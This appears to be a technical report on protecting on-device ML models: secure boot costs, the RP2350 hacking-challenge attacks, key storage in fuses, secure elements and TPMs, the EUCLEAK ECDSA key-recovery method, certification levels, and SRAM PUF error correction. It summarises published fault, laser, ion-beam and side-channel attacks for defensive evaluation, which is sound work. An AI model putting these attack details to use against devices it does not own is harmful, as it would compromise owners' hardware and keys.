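| Oryx Embedded's *Crypto Benchmark on RP2040 MCU* | RP2040 at 125 MHz, software | 281.7 ms | 0.74 MB/s | about 210 KB |
| Microchip's *Performance* | Microcontroller with a hardware security module | 3.1 ms | 126 MB/s | about 390 KB |

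The choice of algorithm can affect start-up time more than the choice of chip. wolfSSL's *About wolfBoot* reports complete start-up times for a 100 KB program on a faster chip from Device A's manufacturer. Start-up took 56 milliseconds with a hash and no signature, 76 with a 256-bit elliptic-curve signature, 297 with a 384-bit one and about 1,590 with Ed25519, another elliptic-curve scheme. The 256-bit figure rose to 353 milliseconds without hand-written assembly code. Banegas and colleagues found that two libraries on a Cortex-M4 took 40 and 1,953 milliseconds to check an Ed25519 signature. The faster library used 13.9 KB of flash and the slower one 5.1 KB. Boot times are therefore of little use for comparing hardware unless the algorithm and library are also listed.

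Slow checks tempt developers to remove them. In *CC2340R5*, a thread on Texas Instruments' forum, Kei reported that MCUboot, a widely used open-source bootloader, took 2 to 3 seconds to verify an image. The respondent said this was expected because the chip has no elliptic-curve accelerator and MCUboot checks the full image at every start. On STMicroelectronics' forum, Peeter, whose device took about 6 seconds to start, considered replacing SHA-256 with a simple checksum or skipping verification, either of which would have removed secure boot's protection against tampering.

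Arm describes a safer shortcut, in which the boot ROM does one full signature check and stores the image's hash where only the ROM can access it. At later starts, it hashes the image again and compares the result with the stored value. This saves the signature-checking time, T_sig, but not the hashing time, S / R, so it helps small chips with slow signature code.

It would make no noticeable difference on Device B. wolfSSL measured 0.079 milliseconds for an RSA-2048 signature check on a Raspberry Pi 5, which is negligible next to the nearly 19 seconds it takes to read the file. The card, not the processor, is likely to be the bottleneck, since an older four-core Arm board hashes about 1.2 GB per second, or roughly 0.3 GB per second per core. The whole check therefore takes about as long as reading the file. Much of that is not extra time, because the board has to read the file anyway. On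 a 16 GB board, Linux can usually keep the file in memory after hashing it, and llama.cpp can load it from there. A hash tree avoids a separate pass by spreading the hashing over the reads.

### A test case: the RP2350 hacking challenge

All of this assumes that the first links of the chain hold. There is unusually good public evidence about whether they do on the RP2350, because its maker, Raspberry Pi, paid people to break it. The chip went on sale in August 2024 and costs $1.10 in single units. It has secure boot, 8 KB of OTP and four glitch detectors, which are circuits that reset the chip when they detect a disturbance in its power supply or clock. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes the contest, which offered $10,000 for a secret value stored in the OTP of a locked chip. Nobody had claimed the prize after a month, so the company doubled it and extended the deadline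 to the end of the year. Four entries succeeded, and the security firm Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired separately, found a fifth attack.

*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the attackers' own paper, presents all five attacks. The table combines its account with the equipment list in the *USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the cost estimates in Keysight's *Security Highlight*, and the list of fixes in Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. A4 is the chip revision that went on sale in mid-2025.

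| Attack | Access needed | Result | Protective setting on the original chip | Fixed in A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the power supply of the OTP | Physically modified chip; well under $1,000 of equipment | Disabled processor cores and debugging came back | None | Yes |
| Voltage fault during a restart | Unmodified chip; voltage equipment | Unsigned code ran | Yes, by disabling a restart option | Yes |
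| Laser fault during the signature check | Chip with its back exposed; a home-built laser for under €1,000 | Unsigned firmware passed the check | None | Yes |
| Two electromagnetic faults | Unmodified chip; electromagnetic equipment | Locked OTP became readable and writable | Yes, by disabling the USB bootloader | Yes |
| Imaging the OTP with an ion beam | Opened chip; several days at $400 to $600 an hour | Stored bits became visible, combined in pairs | Partly, by storing secrets in a scrambled form | No |

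The voltage and laser attacks let unsigned code run, and that code can load any model. They therefore defeat all four placements, even if the owner signed the weights. An attacker who re-enables debugging can do the same. The ion-beam attack reads the OTP without changing it. If the OTP holds only a hash of a public key, reading it doesn't help the attacker forge a signature. The attack matters when the OTP also holds a key that decrypts the model.

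The glitch detectors are off by default, and they were less useful than the feature list suggests. Hextree found that even at their most sensitive setting they missed enough voltage faults to make an attack feasible with some effort, and that electromagnetic pulses could target a small area without triggering them. Muench and colleagues point out that the detectors were calibrated for a 150 MHz clock, but the USB bootloader ran on a slower one. Raspberry Pi later said it had lowered its estimates of the detectors' effectiveness and the cost of laser attacks.

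That second correction affects threat statements more generally. This laser cost less than many laptops, so a threat statement cannot assume that only the well-funded attackers in the laboratory profile have one. Keysight's analysts note that someone could build the voltage attacks into a "modchip", a small added circuit that repeats the fault automatically, and that such chips typically cost under $100. An attacker who borrows a device for a day could leave one inside, and the attack could then continue after the device is returned.

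Every attack in the contest required physical access to the chip. The result is fairly encouraging for an owner worried only about malicious software, as in the threat statement for Device A, although the contest offered a cash prize for one secret and was not a search for every flaw. The original chip failed to protect devices that an attacker has captured. The A4 revision corrects four of the five weaknesses, and Raspberry Pi has stopped making the original. The company also used about 30,000 chips of an intermediate revision, A3, with only some of the corrections, in its own Pico 2 boards. The revision is printed on the package, and a comparison that says only "RP2350: secure boot" omits it, though it is what a buyer most needs to know.

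Raspberry Pi started a second hacking contest in July 2025, on the code that decrypts firmware at start-up. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reports that nobody had won after almost six months, when the company removed one of the defences to make the task easier. The contest tested whether firmware stays secret, so it adds little evidence on whether the chip will run the wrong firmware.

### What secure boot misses while the device runs

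Secure boot checks what a device has stored only when the device starts, so a sensor that runs for a year without a reset is checked once in that year. If an attacker rewrites the model partition a day after that check, a program that reads its weights directly from flash will use the new weights immediately, and secure boot will not detect the change until the next start.

Signed software can also contain mistakes. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the application's network code takes control of a program that passed every check, and can then alter the weights in working memory. The next boot will also pass every check, and it will remove the evidence from memory by erasing the altered weights.

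Regular restarts help a little by limiting how long a changed file can stay in use. Restarting once a day would add about 60 milliseconds of checking on Device A and about 19 seconds on Device B. But an attacker who can still get in the same way can repeat the attack after each restart, or restore the original file just before the next one.

Some programs load a new model without restarting, as a server on Device B might do after an update, and the boot check does not cover that model. The program must verify the signature or hash every time it opens a model file, and the program itself must be part of the verified software. The owner also does not know that a boot succeeded unless the device reports it. A board with a swapped card may refuse to start, which from a distance looks the same as a power cut.

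## Where the device keeps its keys: fuses, secure elements and TPMs

A device can check a signed model without holding any secret, though vendors often sell secure elements and TPMs as protection for firmware and models. The security these parts add depends on which keys the device holds and what an attacker could do with a copy of each.

### Which keys model integrity needs

| Task | Key on the device | Secret? | What a copy gives an attacker |
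|---|---|---|---|
| Check the owner's signature on a model | The owner's public key, or its hash | No | Nothing |
| Check a MAC on a model | A key shared with whoever makes the tags | Yes | Forged models for every device with that key |
| Decrypt a model | A decryption key | Yes | The model's weights |
| Sign an attestation report | The device's private key | Yes | False reports in the device's name |

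OTP suits the hash of the owner's public key because its bits can only change from zero to one. An attacker with write access could set more bits, but to get their own key accepted they would need one whose SHA-256 hash has ones everywhere the stored hash does. About 128 of the stored hash's 256 bits are ones, so each attempt has roughly a 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of success. Empty slots are a bigger risk. Some chips reserve several slots for key hashes, and an attacker could fill an empty one with the hash of their own key, so the owner should disable spare slots before shipping.

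Neither reference device needs a secret key under its threat statement, because the attacker is assumed to know the weights already and remote reports are not required. Device A needs a secret key if its owner encrypts part of the classifier, as Kiri and colleagues did, and Device B needs one if someone elsewhere wants proof of what it is running.

Giving each device its own MAC and attestation keys limits the damage from one theft to that device. Separate keys do not contain the theft of a private model, because every device in the fleet decrypts its copy to the same weights, and a thief can get them from the least protected device.

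### Keys in fuses

A fused key is stored inside the main chip, so it needs no extra part on the board. Ali, Omar and colleagues, in *Hardware Root-of-Trust implementations in Trusted Execution Environments*, distinguish such permanent keys from derived keys, which the chip computes from them at run time. The chip feeds the fused key and a label, such as "model decryption" or "attestation", into a one-way function and uses the output as the working key. An attacker who steals one derived key cannot use it to compute the fused key or the other derived keys, but one who copies the fused key can compute them all.

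Locks control which software can use a key. The RP2350 microcontroller divides its OTP into 64 pages of 128 bytes and sets permissions for the Secure and Normal Worlds on each page. Software can tighten these permissions but cannot loosen them until the next reset. Boot code can therefore read a key, decrypt the model and lock the page before the application starts, so an attacker who later takes over the application cannot read the page. An attacker can still read the key if the page is not locked or if they control the boot code.

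An attacker can also work out a key by recording the processor's power consumption during many encryptions, because it varies slightly with the numbers the processor handles. This is called a side-channel attack. The review *Advanced Hardware Security on Embedded Processors* (2026) reports that attacks on unprotected AES need 20 to 375 recordings. Decrypting the 38.625 KB that Kiri and colleagues encrypted takes about 2,500 AES operations, so a single start-up of Device A could in principle give an attacker enough recordings.

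The usual defence is masking, in which software splits each secret value into random parts so that the power drawn no longer varies with the real value. According to the same review, masking increases the time for one AES operation on a Cortex-M4 from about 1,500 processor cycles to between 5,290 and 7,422. On Device A, which has a similar core and no AES hardware, decrypting those layers would take roughly 120 to 170 milliseconds instead of 34, which is acceptable when an inference takes 1.16 seconds.

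Raspberry Pi supplies masked AES software for the RP2350 and has made it the target of its second hacking contest. Raspberry Pi's own team could tell a key of all zeros from a key of all ones by measuring power consumption, but the company says this did not help them narrow down a real key.

Fuses cost almost nothing, but Cirne, Sousa and colleagues found in *Hardware security for IoT identity assurance* that almost all IoT devices lack secure storage because of its price or the expertise it requires. They also point out that the customer can be the attacker. A household with a smart meter has a reason to tamper with it and plenty of time to do so.

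### Keys in a separate chip

A secure element keeps the key in its own package and accepts requests such as "sign this hash". An attacker who takes over the main processor cannot copy the key but can send requests, and so may obtain signatures on false attestations. This access ends when the owner cleans the device, whereas a copied key would keep working.

These chips usually sit on a slow two-wire connection. At 400 kilobits per second, a common speed, Device A would need nearly 2 seconds to send its 76 KB classifier to a secure element, and Device B would need about 12 hours to send its 1.93 GB model. The main processor therefore hashes the model itself and sends the 32-byte result in less than a millisecond. The device still needs secure boot, because the same processor also decides what to load. An attacker who controls the processor can send the hash of the approved model, receive a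 genuine "valid", and run a different model.

Someone with a captured device can also read or alter the messages between the main chip and a separate secure element or TPM, unless the two chips encrypt and authenticate them. That requires a shared key in the main chip, so the owner still has to protect a key in fuses.

The 2026 review gives a price of $0.50 to $2.00 for a secure element, but this is a rough estimate because it names no supplier or order size. Raspberry Pi sells its smallest RP2350 microcontroller for $1.10 singly and $0.80 on a large reel, so a secure element could add between about half and two and a half times the price of the microcontroller. The secure element draws power mainly when it works, which may be one second a day on a battery-powered sensor, so its sleep current is the figure to ask a supplier for.

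A discrete TPM is also a separate chip and gives an attacker on the main processor the same limited access. But it has a standard set of commands, which Linux already supports, and it can tie the use of a key to recorded measurements. These features make it a natural addition to Device B, though it is more than a small sensor usually needs.

### A TPM in firmware

A firmware TPM is a program that offers the same commands as a TPM chip but runs in the main processor's TEE. It typically encrypts its keys with a key derived from fuses and stores them in ordinary flash. It needs no extra chip and no exposed wires, and the fast main processor does the arithmetic, but its keys are only as safe as the TEE. An attacker who controls the ordinary operating system can use the keys but not copy them, while one who exploits a flaw in the Secure World can copy them all. Ali and colleagues note that TrustZone's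 threat model leaves out physical attacks.

On Device B, a firmware TPM would be a poor choice because the Normal World can reach the memory that the Secure World uses. The nearest equivalent on Device A is Trusted Firmware-M, an open-source set of Secure World services for keys and storage. According to the 2026 review, its medium-sized version uses about 60 KB of working memory and 99 KB of flash, roughly a fifth to a quarter of Device A's total for each.

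| Option | Where the secret sits | If an attacker controls the ordinary software | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses or OTP | Main chip | Can copy the key unless earlier code has locked it away | No extra part |
| Secure element | Separate chip | Can use the key but not copy it | $0.50 to $2.00 (estimate) |
| Discrete TPM | Separate chip | Can use the key, within any limits set on it | An extra chip, usually dearer than a basic secure element |
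| Firmware TPM | Main chip's fuses and encrypted flash | Can use the key but not copy it while the Secure World holds | Memory, and a sound Secure World |

The third column covers only software. An attacker with physical access to the device has other ways to get at the key, and researchers have found such attacks on most of these options in the last few years.

### Reading a key out of fuses

The RP2350 stores OTP bits in antifuses, tiny insulating layers that break down when programmed. Suppliers described their contents as virtually impossible to read. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* why that once seemed reasonable. The breaks are too small to see with an ordinary electron microscope, and imaging them with a stronger one costs about $3,000 per bit, or more than half a million dollars for a 256-bit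 key.

The IOActive team found a way to read the memory without seeing the breaks. They polished the chip down to the metal contacts above the memory and scanned it with a beam of positive ions. Charge drains away through a programmed cell, so its contact looks bright, while charge builds up above an unprogrammed cell and its contact looks dark.

The team needed two test chips and three days to work out which contact belonged to which address, and it published the map. An attacker who uses the map needs one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours on a machine that rents for about $200 an hour, or twice that with an operator. This is lower than the hourly figure in Keysight's estimate. At either rate, extracting a key now costs thousands of dollars, down from hundreds of thousands.

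Two cells share each contact, so a bright spot in the image shows only that at least one of them holds a one. This may not protect much in practice. The RP2350 sets permissions page by page, so an owner is likely to give a key its own page and leave the rest blank. The blank cells hold only zeros, so the image then shows the whole key.

Raspberry Pi responded with a software workaround in which the owner stores each bit next to its opposite, so that every pair contains exactly one programmed cell and every contact looks bright. In case someone learns to tell the paired cells apart, Raspberry Pi also advises storing a much longer block and hashing it to obtain the key, so that a single misread bit would produce the wrong key. Zonenberg and colleagues prefer using signatures or keys that differ between devices, so that the device holds no valuable secret to read.

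A chip's locks can fail even if its memory resists attack. Plin's *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (November 2026) describes reading a 128-bit test secret from the A4 revision with the glitch detectors at their most sensitive setting. The chip stores the setting that disables debugging in eight copies, which makes it hard to corrupt, but a single unprotected register can override it while the chip runs. Plin located the register by comparing infrared images of the working chip, then hit two spots 1.7 micrometres apart with a laser, which reopened the debug port in as little as five seconds.

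This was not enough to read the secret, because the signed firmware had already closed its page. Plin then used the chip's rescue reset, which restarts the processor and holds it before any firmware runs. The reset restored the permissions stored in OTP, which let the Secure World read the page, and a second round of laser pulses reopened the port. Firmware cannot fully prevent the attack because it is not yet running at that point. The equipment cost about $250,000, the attack requires exposing the back of the chip, and Plin tested only one chip. Plin told Raspberry Pi in July 2026 and concludes that the register needs the redundancy that the stored settings already have.

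Attacks on the locks can also be much cheaper. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) put the price of voltage-fault tools at tens of dollars and of electromagnetic-fault tools at a few hundred. Of the ten published attacks on car components they examined, seven went through a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four attacked a cryptographic computation. A buyer comparing fuses with secure elements should therefore ask about the debug port as well as the memory.

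### Stealing a key from a certified chip

Secure elements are designed to resist an attacker with physical access to them, and they usually do. The best-known recent exception is an attack on chips from Infineon, one of the largest makers. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) demonstrates the attack on a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites.

The attack targets the elliptic-curve signature scheme ECDSA. To sign a hash h with its private key d, the chip picks a fresh random number k, derives a public value r from it, and computes

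s = k<sup>−1</sup>(h + r·d) mod N

where N is a fixed public number. The signature is the pair (r, s). Anyone who learns k for just one signature can rearrange the formula and obtain the private key:

d = r<sup>−1</sup>(s·k − h) mod N

Infineon's software computed k<sup>−1</sup> with a method whose steps took slightly different times for different numbers. Roche measured those times by recording the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a probe. The software first multiplied k by a random mask, but the mask was small enough to find by brute force. An attacker needs a few minutes with the opened device. The calculation afterwards took about 24 hours, and Roche expects more engineering would bring it under one hour.

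Roche found the same leak in Infineon's Optiga Trust M, a secure element for IoT devices, and in an Optiga TPM on an evaluation board for the Raspberry Pi, the kind of part that Device B's owner might add. Roche demonstrated full key theft only on the YubiKey and a smart card, but the attack would still fit Device B's threat statement, in which someone borrows the board for a day. With a stolen attestation key, the borrower could return the board and then sign reports in its name from anywhere. The attack does not affect a chip that only checks signatures, because that chip holds no private key.

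Infineon wrote a patch. NinjaLab, Roche's company, reports that YubiKeys moved to a different cryptographic library with firmware 5.7 in May 2024. STMicroelectronics stated that its products with certified side-channel resistance are unaffected because they compute the inverse in constant time. Infineon's case is not unique. In 2021 NinjaLab extracted a key from an older NXP secure element after about ten hours of access. TPM-Fail, published in 2019, recovered keys by timing signatures on Intel's firmware TPM and on a TPM chip from STMicroelectronics.

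### What evaluation levels test

Manufacturers pay independent laboratories to attack their chips, and the resulting levels appear in most comparisons. Three schemes matter for IoT devices:

| Scheme | What the evaluation involves |
|---|---|
| PSA Certified, founded by Arm and partners | Level 1: a questionnaire about the design. Level 2: laboratory tests against software attacks. Level 3: also side channels and faults |
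| SESIP, a scheme for IoT platforms | Level 1: mainly the developer's own assessment. Level 2: attacks without inside knowledge. Level 3: attacks with the source code. Levels 4 and 5: attackers of moderate and high potential |
| Common Criteria, the scheme behind smart cards | The AVA_VAN grade runs from 1 to 5. Grade 4 means resistance to attackers of moderate potential, and grade 5 to those of high potential |

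Certification levels are not equivalent across schemes. A PSA Level 3 chip has been tested against physical attacks, but SESIP Level 3 need not involve the same tests. Common Criteria products also carry an overall EAL number, which covers documentation and development as well as resistance to attack. The AVA_VAN grade is more useful for judging the risk of key theft.

Attack potential is a score that adds up the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack takes. Breier and Hou show how unstable these scores are, using the version in the car industry's security standard. The first person to attack a chip may need months, while someone following the published method needs days. In their examples, this difference alone changed the total by up to 16 points, and the whole "medium" band is 6 points wide. Two other methods in the same standard give every attack that needs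 physical access a "very low" feasibility rating. They therefore rate extracting a fleet-wide key through an open debug port the same as extracting a key from an evaluated secure element.

A chip with a high Common Criteria grade can still have a security flaw. Roche estimates that the Infineon flaw existed for more than 14 years and went undetected through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, at grade 4 for the TPMs and grade 5 for the other chips. These evaluations are still among the hardest tests that a commercial chip faces, but a grade shows only that one laboratory failed to break one version of the chip at the time of testing.

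The cost of security evaluation is another reason a small manufacturer might buy a secure element. The 2026 review estimates that a PSA Level 3 evaluation takes 12 to 18 months and costs $100,000 to $500,000. Spread over 10,000 devices, that is $10 to $50 each, many times the estimated price of an already certified chip. However, the certificate covers only the chip, not the board, the wires or the software that selects which model to load.

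A TPM's certificate also applies to specific firmware. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected software, and a spokesperson said that some affected products can be updated and others cannot. Anyone adding such a TPM to Device B should therefore compare the chip's firmware version with the one on the certificate, because an old chip in a distributor's stock can have the same product name as a corrected one.

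## Keys regenerated from the chip itself: physical unclonable functions

Attackers can read a key out of fuses because it stays there when the power is off. A PUF avoids that by measuring the key afresh at each start and erasing it after use. But some bits vary between measurements, and a key with one wrong bit is useless, so a PUF needs error correction.

### Memory as a fingerprint

The most common PUF for small devices uses SRAM, which nearly every microcontroller has. Each SRAM cell consists mainly of two small circuits that hold each other in one of two states, 0 or 1. When the power comes on, the cell settles into one of these states before any program writes to it. Tiny differences between its transistors determine which state, and most cells settle the same way every time.

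In *PUF for the Commons*, Kietzmann, Schmidt and Wählisch (2023) read this start-up pattern on 708 boards of the same type in a French research testbed. Each board had a Cortex-M3 microcontroller with 64 KB of SRAM. The patterns from two boards differed in 48% of their bits on average, close to the 50% expected from random bits. Two readings of the same board differed in about 6%.

Chips with a purpose-built PUF often use ring oscillators instead. These are small circuit loops that switch back and forth at slightly different speeds, and comparing the speeds of two loops yields a bit.

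An SRAM PUF has to run before any other code writes to the memory and after the memory has lost its old contents. Kietzmann and colleagues found traces of old data when the power had been off for less than 3 milliseconds, and they cite work in which traces lasted for seconds. They therefore recommend turning the power off for one second. They also added a check that skips the PUF after a quick restart, because the device would otherwise compute a wrong key from leftover data.

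### Enrolment and reconstruction

Enrolment happens once, in a trusted place such as the factory. The usual method, called code-offset, works like this with the simplest error-correcting code, repetition:

1. The device powers up and reads a block of SRAM, the reference pattern X.
2. It generates random secret bits and repeats each one seven times, which gives a codeword C as long as X.
3. It compares X and C bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result, W = X ⊕ C, is the helper data, which goes into ordinary flash.
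4. It hashes X to obtain the key, then erases X, C and the key.

At every later start, the device reconstructs the key:

1. It reads the same block again and gets Y, which differs from X in a few places.
2. It computes W ⊕ Y. The result is C, with an error wherever Y differs from X.
3. It takes a majority vote in each group of seven bits, which restores C.
4. It computes W ⊕ C, which is X again, and hashes it to obtain the same key.

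Suppose seven cells start as 1011001 and the secret bit is 1. The helper data is then 0100110. If the third cell flips at the next start, the device reads 1001001 and XORs it with the helper data to get 1101111. Six of the seven bits are ones, so the device recovers the secret bit as 1.

The device can also use the secret bits themselves as the key. *Secret Key Agreement with Physical Unclonable Functions* (2020) distinguishes this approach, key binding, from generating the key from the pattern. With binding, the owner can choose the key and later replace it by enrolling the device again.

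### How often the key fails

With 5% of bits wrong, a group of seven gives the wrong answer when four or more of its bits are wrong. The probability is

q = Σ C(7, k) · 0.05<sup>k</sup> · 0.95<sup>7−k</sup>, summed over k = 4 to 7, or about 0.00019

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k bits out of seven. A 128-bit key fails if any of its 128 groups fails, so the failure rate is 1 − (1 − q)<sup>128</sup>, or about 2.45%. In a fleet of a million devices that start once a day, that is 24,500 failures a day.

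| Code | SRAM read, and helper data stored | Starts in which the key fails | Failures a day in a million devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 repeats | 112 bytes | 2.45% | 24,500 |
| 15 repeats | 240 bytes | 0.0023% | 23 |
| 19 repeats | 304 bytes | 0.00008% | 0.8 |
| 5 repeats plus Golay code | 240 bytes | 0.00003% | 0.3 |

The last row shows the code that Kietzmann and colleagues recommend for their boards, at the same 5% error rate. A Golay code turns 12 bits into 24 and can correct up to three errors in those 24. Combined with five repeats, it uses as much memory as 15 repeats alone, protects 192 secret bits instead of 128, and fails far less often. Reconstruction took 10 to 20 milliseconds on their boards.

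The industry standard is one failure in a million key reconstructions, according to *SecuCode* (2018). *A Robust SRAM-PUF Key Generation Scheme Based on Polar Codes* (2017) aims for one in a billion on memory with 15% to 25% of bits wrong, which requires much more elaborate codes. Rates this low are hard to confirm by experiment. Kietzmann and colleagues saw no failures in about 180,000 reconstructions per setting and give an error rate below 3 in 100 million, but that rate is for single bits. For whole keys, their test makes a failure rate above about 1 in 60,000 unlikely. At that rate, a million devices that each rebuild their key once a day would still have about 17 failures a day.

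Leaving out unstable cells also reduces failures. Korenda, Afghah and colleagues (2019), in *A Proof of Concept SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function (PUF) Key Generation Mechanism*, switched memory chips off and on repeatedly during enrolment and dropped every cell that changed. The error rate started at 3% to 5%, fell to about 1% after four cycles, and was below 0.1% after 25. At 0.1%, five repeats would limit failures to about one in a million starts. But each device needs its own list of usable cells, which takes up storage and lengthens enrolment.

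### What the helper data gives away

Error correction needs only 240 bytes of memory, less than a thousandth of Device A's SRAM. The bigger problem is secrecy, because the helper data is stored in ordinary flash, where an attacker with a captured device can read it.

An attacker who reads the helper data 0100110 in the example above learns that the seven cells started as either 1011001 or 0100110. That reveals six of the seven bits. If zeros and ones are equally likely, the attacker still has to guess the remaining bit of each group, so the 128 groups together make a full-strength key.

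Many chips do not start with equal numbers of zeros and ones. On one set of Arduino boards, 62.7% of the cells started as ones (Wang, Selimis and colleagues, 2020, *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*). The attacker can then guess whichever of the two patterns has more ones. If the cells are independent, this guess is right about 85% of the time with 15 repeats, so the chance of guessing the whole key at the first attempt is 1 in 2<sup>31</sup> (about one in two billion) instead of 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>. With 19 repeats it is 1 in 2<sup>25</sup>. More repetition makes the key more reliable but easier to guess. Hashing the pattern doesn't help, because the attacker can hash guesses too.

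Designers correct the imbalance first or use a better code. Wang and colleagues cite methods that work when as many as 75% of cells start the same way. Kietzmann and colleagues found a subtler imbalance on their boards. The total numbers of zeros and ones were nearly equal, but particular cells tended to start the same way on about 60% of boards, so an attacker could learn the tendency by measuring other boards of the same type. They calculated that their recommended code, which uses five repeats, leaves 144 bits of strength, while 13 repeats would leave only 82.

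Helper data also has to be protected against changes. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) warns that if the designer chose the code carelessly, an attacker can learn a good deal about the key by altering the helper data, for instance by changing a few bits and watching whether the device still starts.

### Temperature and ageing

Heat and cold can affect the failure rate more than the choice between 15 and 19 repeats. Kietzmann and colleagues cite a measurement in which the share of wrong bits rose from 6% to 10% at −40 °C and 80 °C. At 10%, a key with 15 repeats fails in 0.43% of starts, or 4,300 times a day in the million-device fleet. A failure rate measured indoors is therefore a poor guide to how often a camera mounted in the sun will fail.

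Ageing works more slowly. A transistor gets weaker when it is switched on for a long time, which gradually cancels the imbalance that made an SRAM cell settle one way. Wang and colleagues ran 16 Arduino boards continuously for two years, from February 2017, and read each board's memory about 11 million times. The average share of bits that differed from the first reading rose from 2.49% to 2.97%. Earlier tests that sped up ageing with heat and high voltage had predicted a steeper rise.

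The effect on a key depends on the error-correcting code. With seven repeats, the rise would double the failure rate, from 0.16% to 0.32% of starts. With 15 repeats, a million devices would have fewer than one failure a day both before and after the rise. The test covered only one type of board at room temperature, for much less time than many meters and sensors stay in service. All four authors worked for Intrinsic-ID, a company that sells SRAM PUFs.

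Kietzmann and colleagues, who had no stake in the product, measured boards that had been in use for up to nine years. The first 26.5 KB of memory, where programs usually keep their data, showed the most wear, so they placed the PUF elsewhere. But they had no readings from when the boards were new, so they could not count how many bits had changed.

Claims about how widely PUFs are used also tend to come from vendors. Wang and colleagues say that Microsemi and NXP have put SRAM PUFs into commercial products, but don't give a number of devices. Anyone quoting a device count in a comparison should state who supplied it and whether it covers all chips sold or only those whose owners use the PUF.

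### PUFs added by software

An owner can sometimes add a PUF to a device already in the field with a software update. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveys 37 such designs, which need no hardware changes. The times below come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Source of the fingerprint | Time for a response | Main limit |
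|---|---|---|
| SRAM at start-up | Milliseconds to seconds | Normally readable only at start-up |
| SRAM errors at reduced voltage | About 125 ms | Needs control of the voltage |
| DRAM errors at shortened timings | 3 to 90 ms | Needs fine control of memory timing |
| DRAM cells left without a refresh | 1 to 6 minutes | Slow |
| Rowhammer flips in DRAM | 1 to 2 minutes | Ageing and few usable bits |
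| DRAM at start-up | Minutes | Hard to read while the device runs |
| Flash after repeated writing | Minutes (estimate) | Slow, and wears out the flash |
| Processor or other circuits run too fast | Microseconds | Not shown on an unmodified commercial processor |
| Motion sensors | Seconds | Someone has to shake the device |

Seven of the eight SRAM designs can be read only at start-up. Li and Merchant count this as a drawback, because a running device would have to restart to regenerate its key, and they want response times no longer than one inference. That standard seems too strict for a model key, because a device can derive the key once per start and keep it in isolated memory. The limit also helps against an attacker who has taken over the ordinary software and could use a PUF that works at any time. Trusted start-up code reads the pattern and overwrites it, and nobody can read it again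 until the next power-off.

Li and Merchant name four open problems. First, software often cannot reach the electrical behaviour it needs, because chips hide it and their firmware is closed. Second, few designs (the survey names four) report how much secrecy survives error correction. Third, most of the designs that work at any time are slow. Fourth, many papers don't define the attacker, although one who controls the operating system could query the PUF, replay old responses or change the helper data. The missing secrecy figures are especially serious for a buyer, because without them a "128-bit PUF key" could be as weak as the 31-bit example above.

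Device A has no built-in PUF, but its 256 KB of SRAM could in principle serve as a start-up PUF. The owner would first have to measure the noise and imbalance of that particular chip over the temperatures the product will operate at.

### What a PUF adds to model integrity

A PUF gives a device a key that no other device has, but it does not check the model. Even with a perfect PUF, if an attacker replaces an unencrypted classifier, the device runs the replacement unless other code compares it with an approved version.

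The device could check the owner's signature once, when a new model arrives, and then compute a MAC on the model with its PUF key. At later starts it would check only the MAC, avoiding the slow signature check on Device A. A model copied to another device would fail the MAC check there. But an attacker could restore an old model together with its old MAC, so the device also needs a protected version number.

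The key can also bind an encrypted model to one device. Encrypting Device A's classifier separately for a million devices would produce 76 GB of files. It is simpler to encrypt the model once and encrypt the 16-byte model key separately for each device, which takes 16 MB in total. Either way, the whole fleet shares one model, so its secrecy depends on the least protected device.

Some researchers have scrambled the weights with PUF bits instead of using standard encryption. One scheme swaps neighbouring columns of weights in a small digit classifier according to a 256-bit PUF key, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 96% to 53% without the key. Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, undid the scrambling without attacking the PUF. They assumed that the attacker has the scrambled weights, the network's structure and 5,000 labelled images.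 For each pair of columns, they tried both orders and kept the more accurate one. This took about seven minutes, recovered 85% of the key bits and restored accuracy to 93%.

The scheme failed because a partly correct key gives a partly working model, so the attacker can test one bit at a time. With a standard cipher such as AES, a key with one wrong bit decrypts the whole model to random noise. The experiment was somewhat easier than a real attack because Basak and colleagues simulated the PUF with random bits and used the same key for all three layers. Even so, a vendor that uses its own scrambling method should have to explain why this attack doesn't apply.

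Even good encryption protects only the stored copy of a model. *Tessera* (2026) reports reading all the weights of three models from main memory on an NVIDIA Jetson board, through a standard Linux interface and without exploiting any flaw.

An extreme way to tie a model to hardware is to build its weights into the chip. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the company Taalas makes chips that each run one model, at about 17,000 tokens per second per user. This design prevents attackers from swapping or rolling back the weights, but it also prevents the owner from updating them.

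### A PUF joined to secure boot

A PUF is most useful when the boot code controls it. Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT*, built such a design around a processor based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. They tested it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. At each start, the boot ROM does the following:

1. It measures ring oscillators and combines the result with helper data from the SD card to recover a random secret by majority vote.
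2. It derives a key pair from the secret and compares it with a certificate that the manufacturer signed. If they don't match, the device stops.
3. It checks the signature on the firmware.
4. It hashes the firmware together with the secret to produce a second secret for the firmware to use. Changed firmware would get a different one.
5. It erases the first secret and blocks access to the PUF until the next reset.

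The firmware then derives a separate secret for each isolated program from that program's hash. This layered identity follows an industry standard for attestation. If the owner compiles a model into one of those programs, any change to the model also changes the program's keys, so a remote party can detect it.

The design does not cover a model stored as a file unless the owner extends it. The signature check is compulsory only for the firmware and optional for the operating system and filesystem. Device B has the same gap, and a PUF does not close it.

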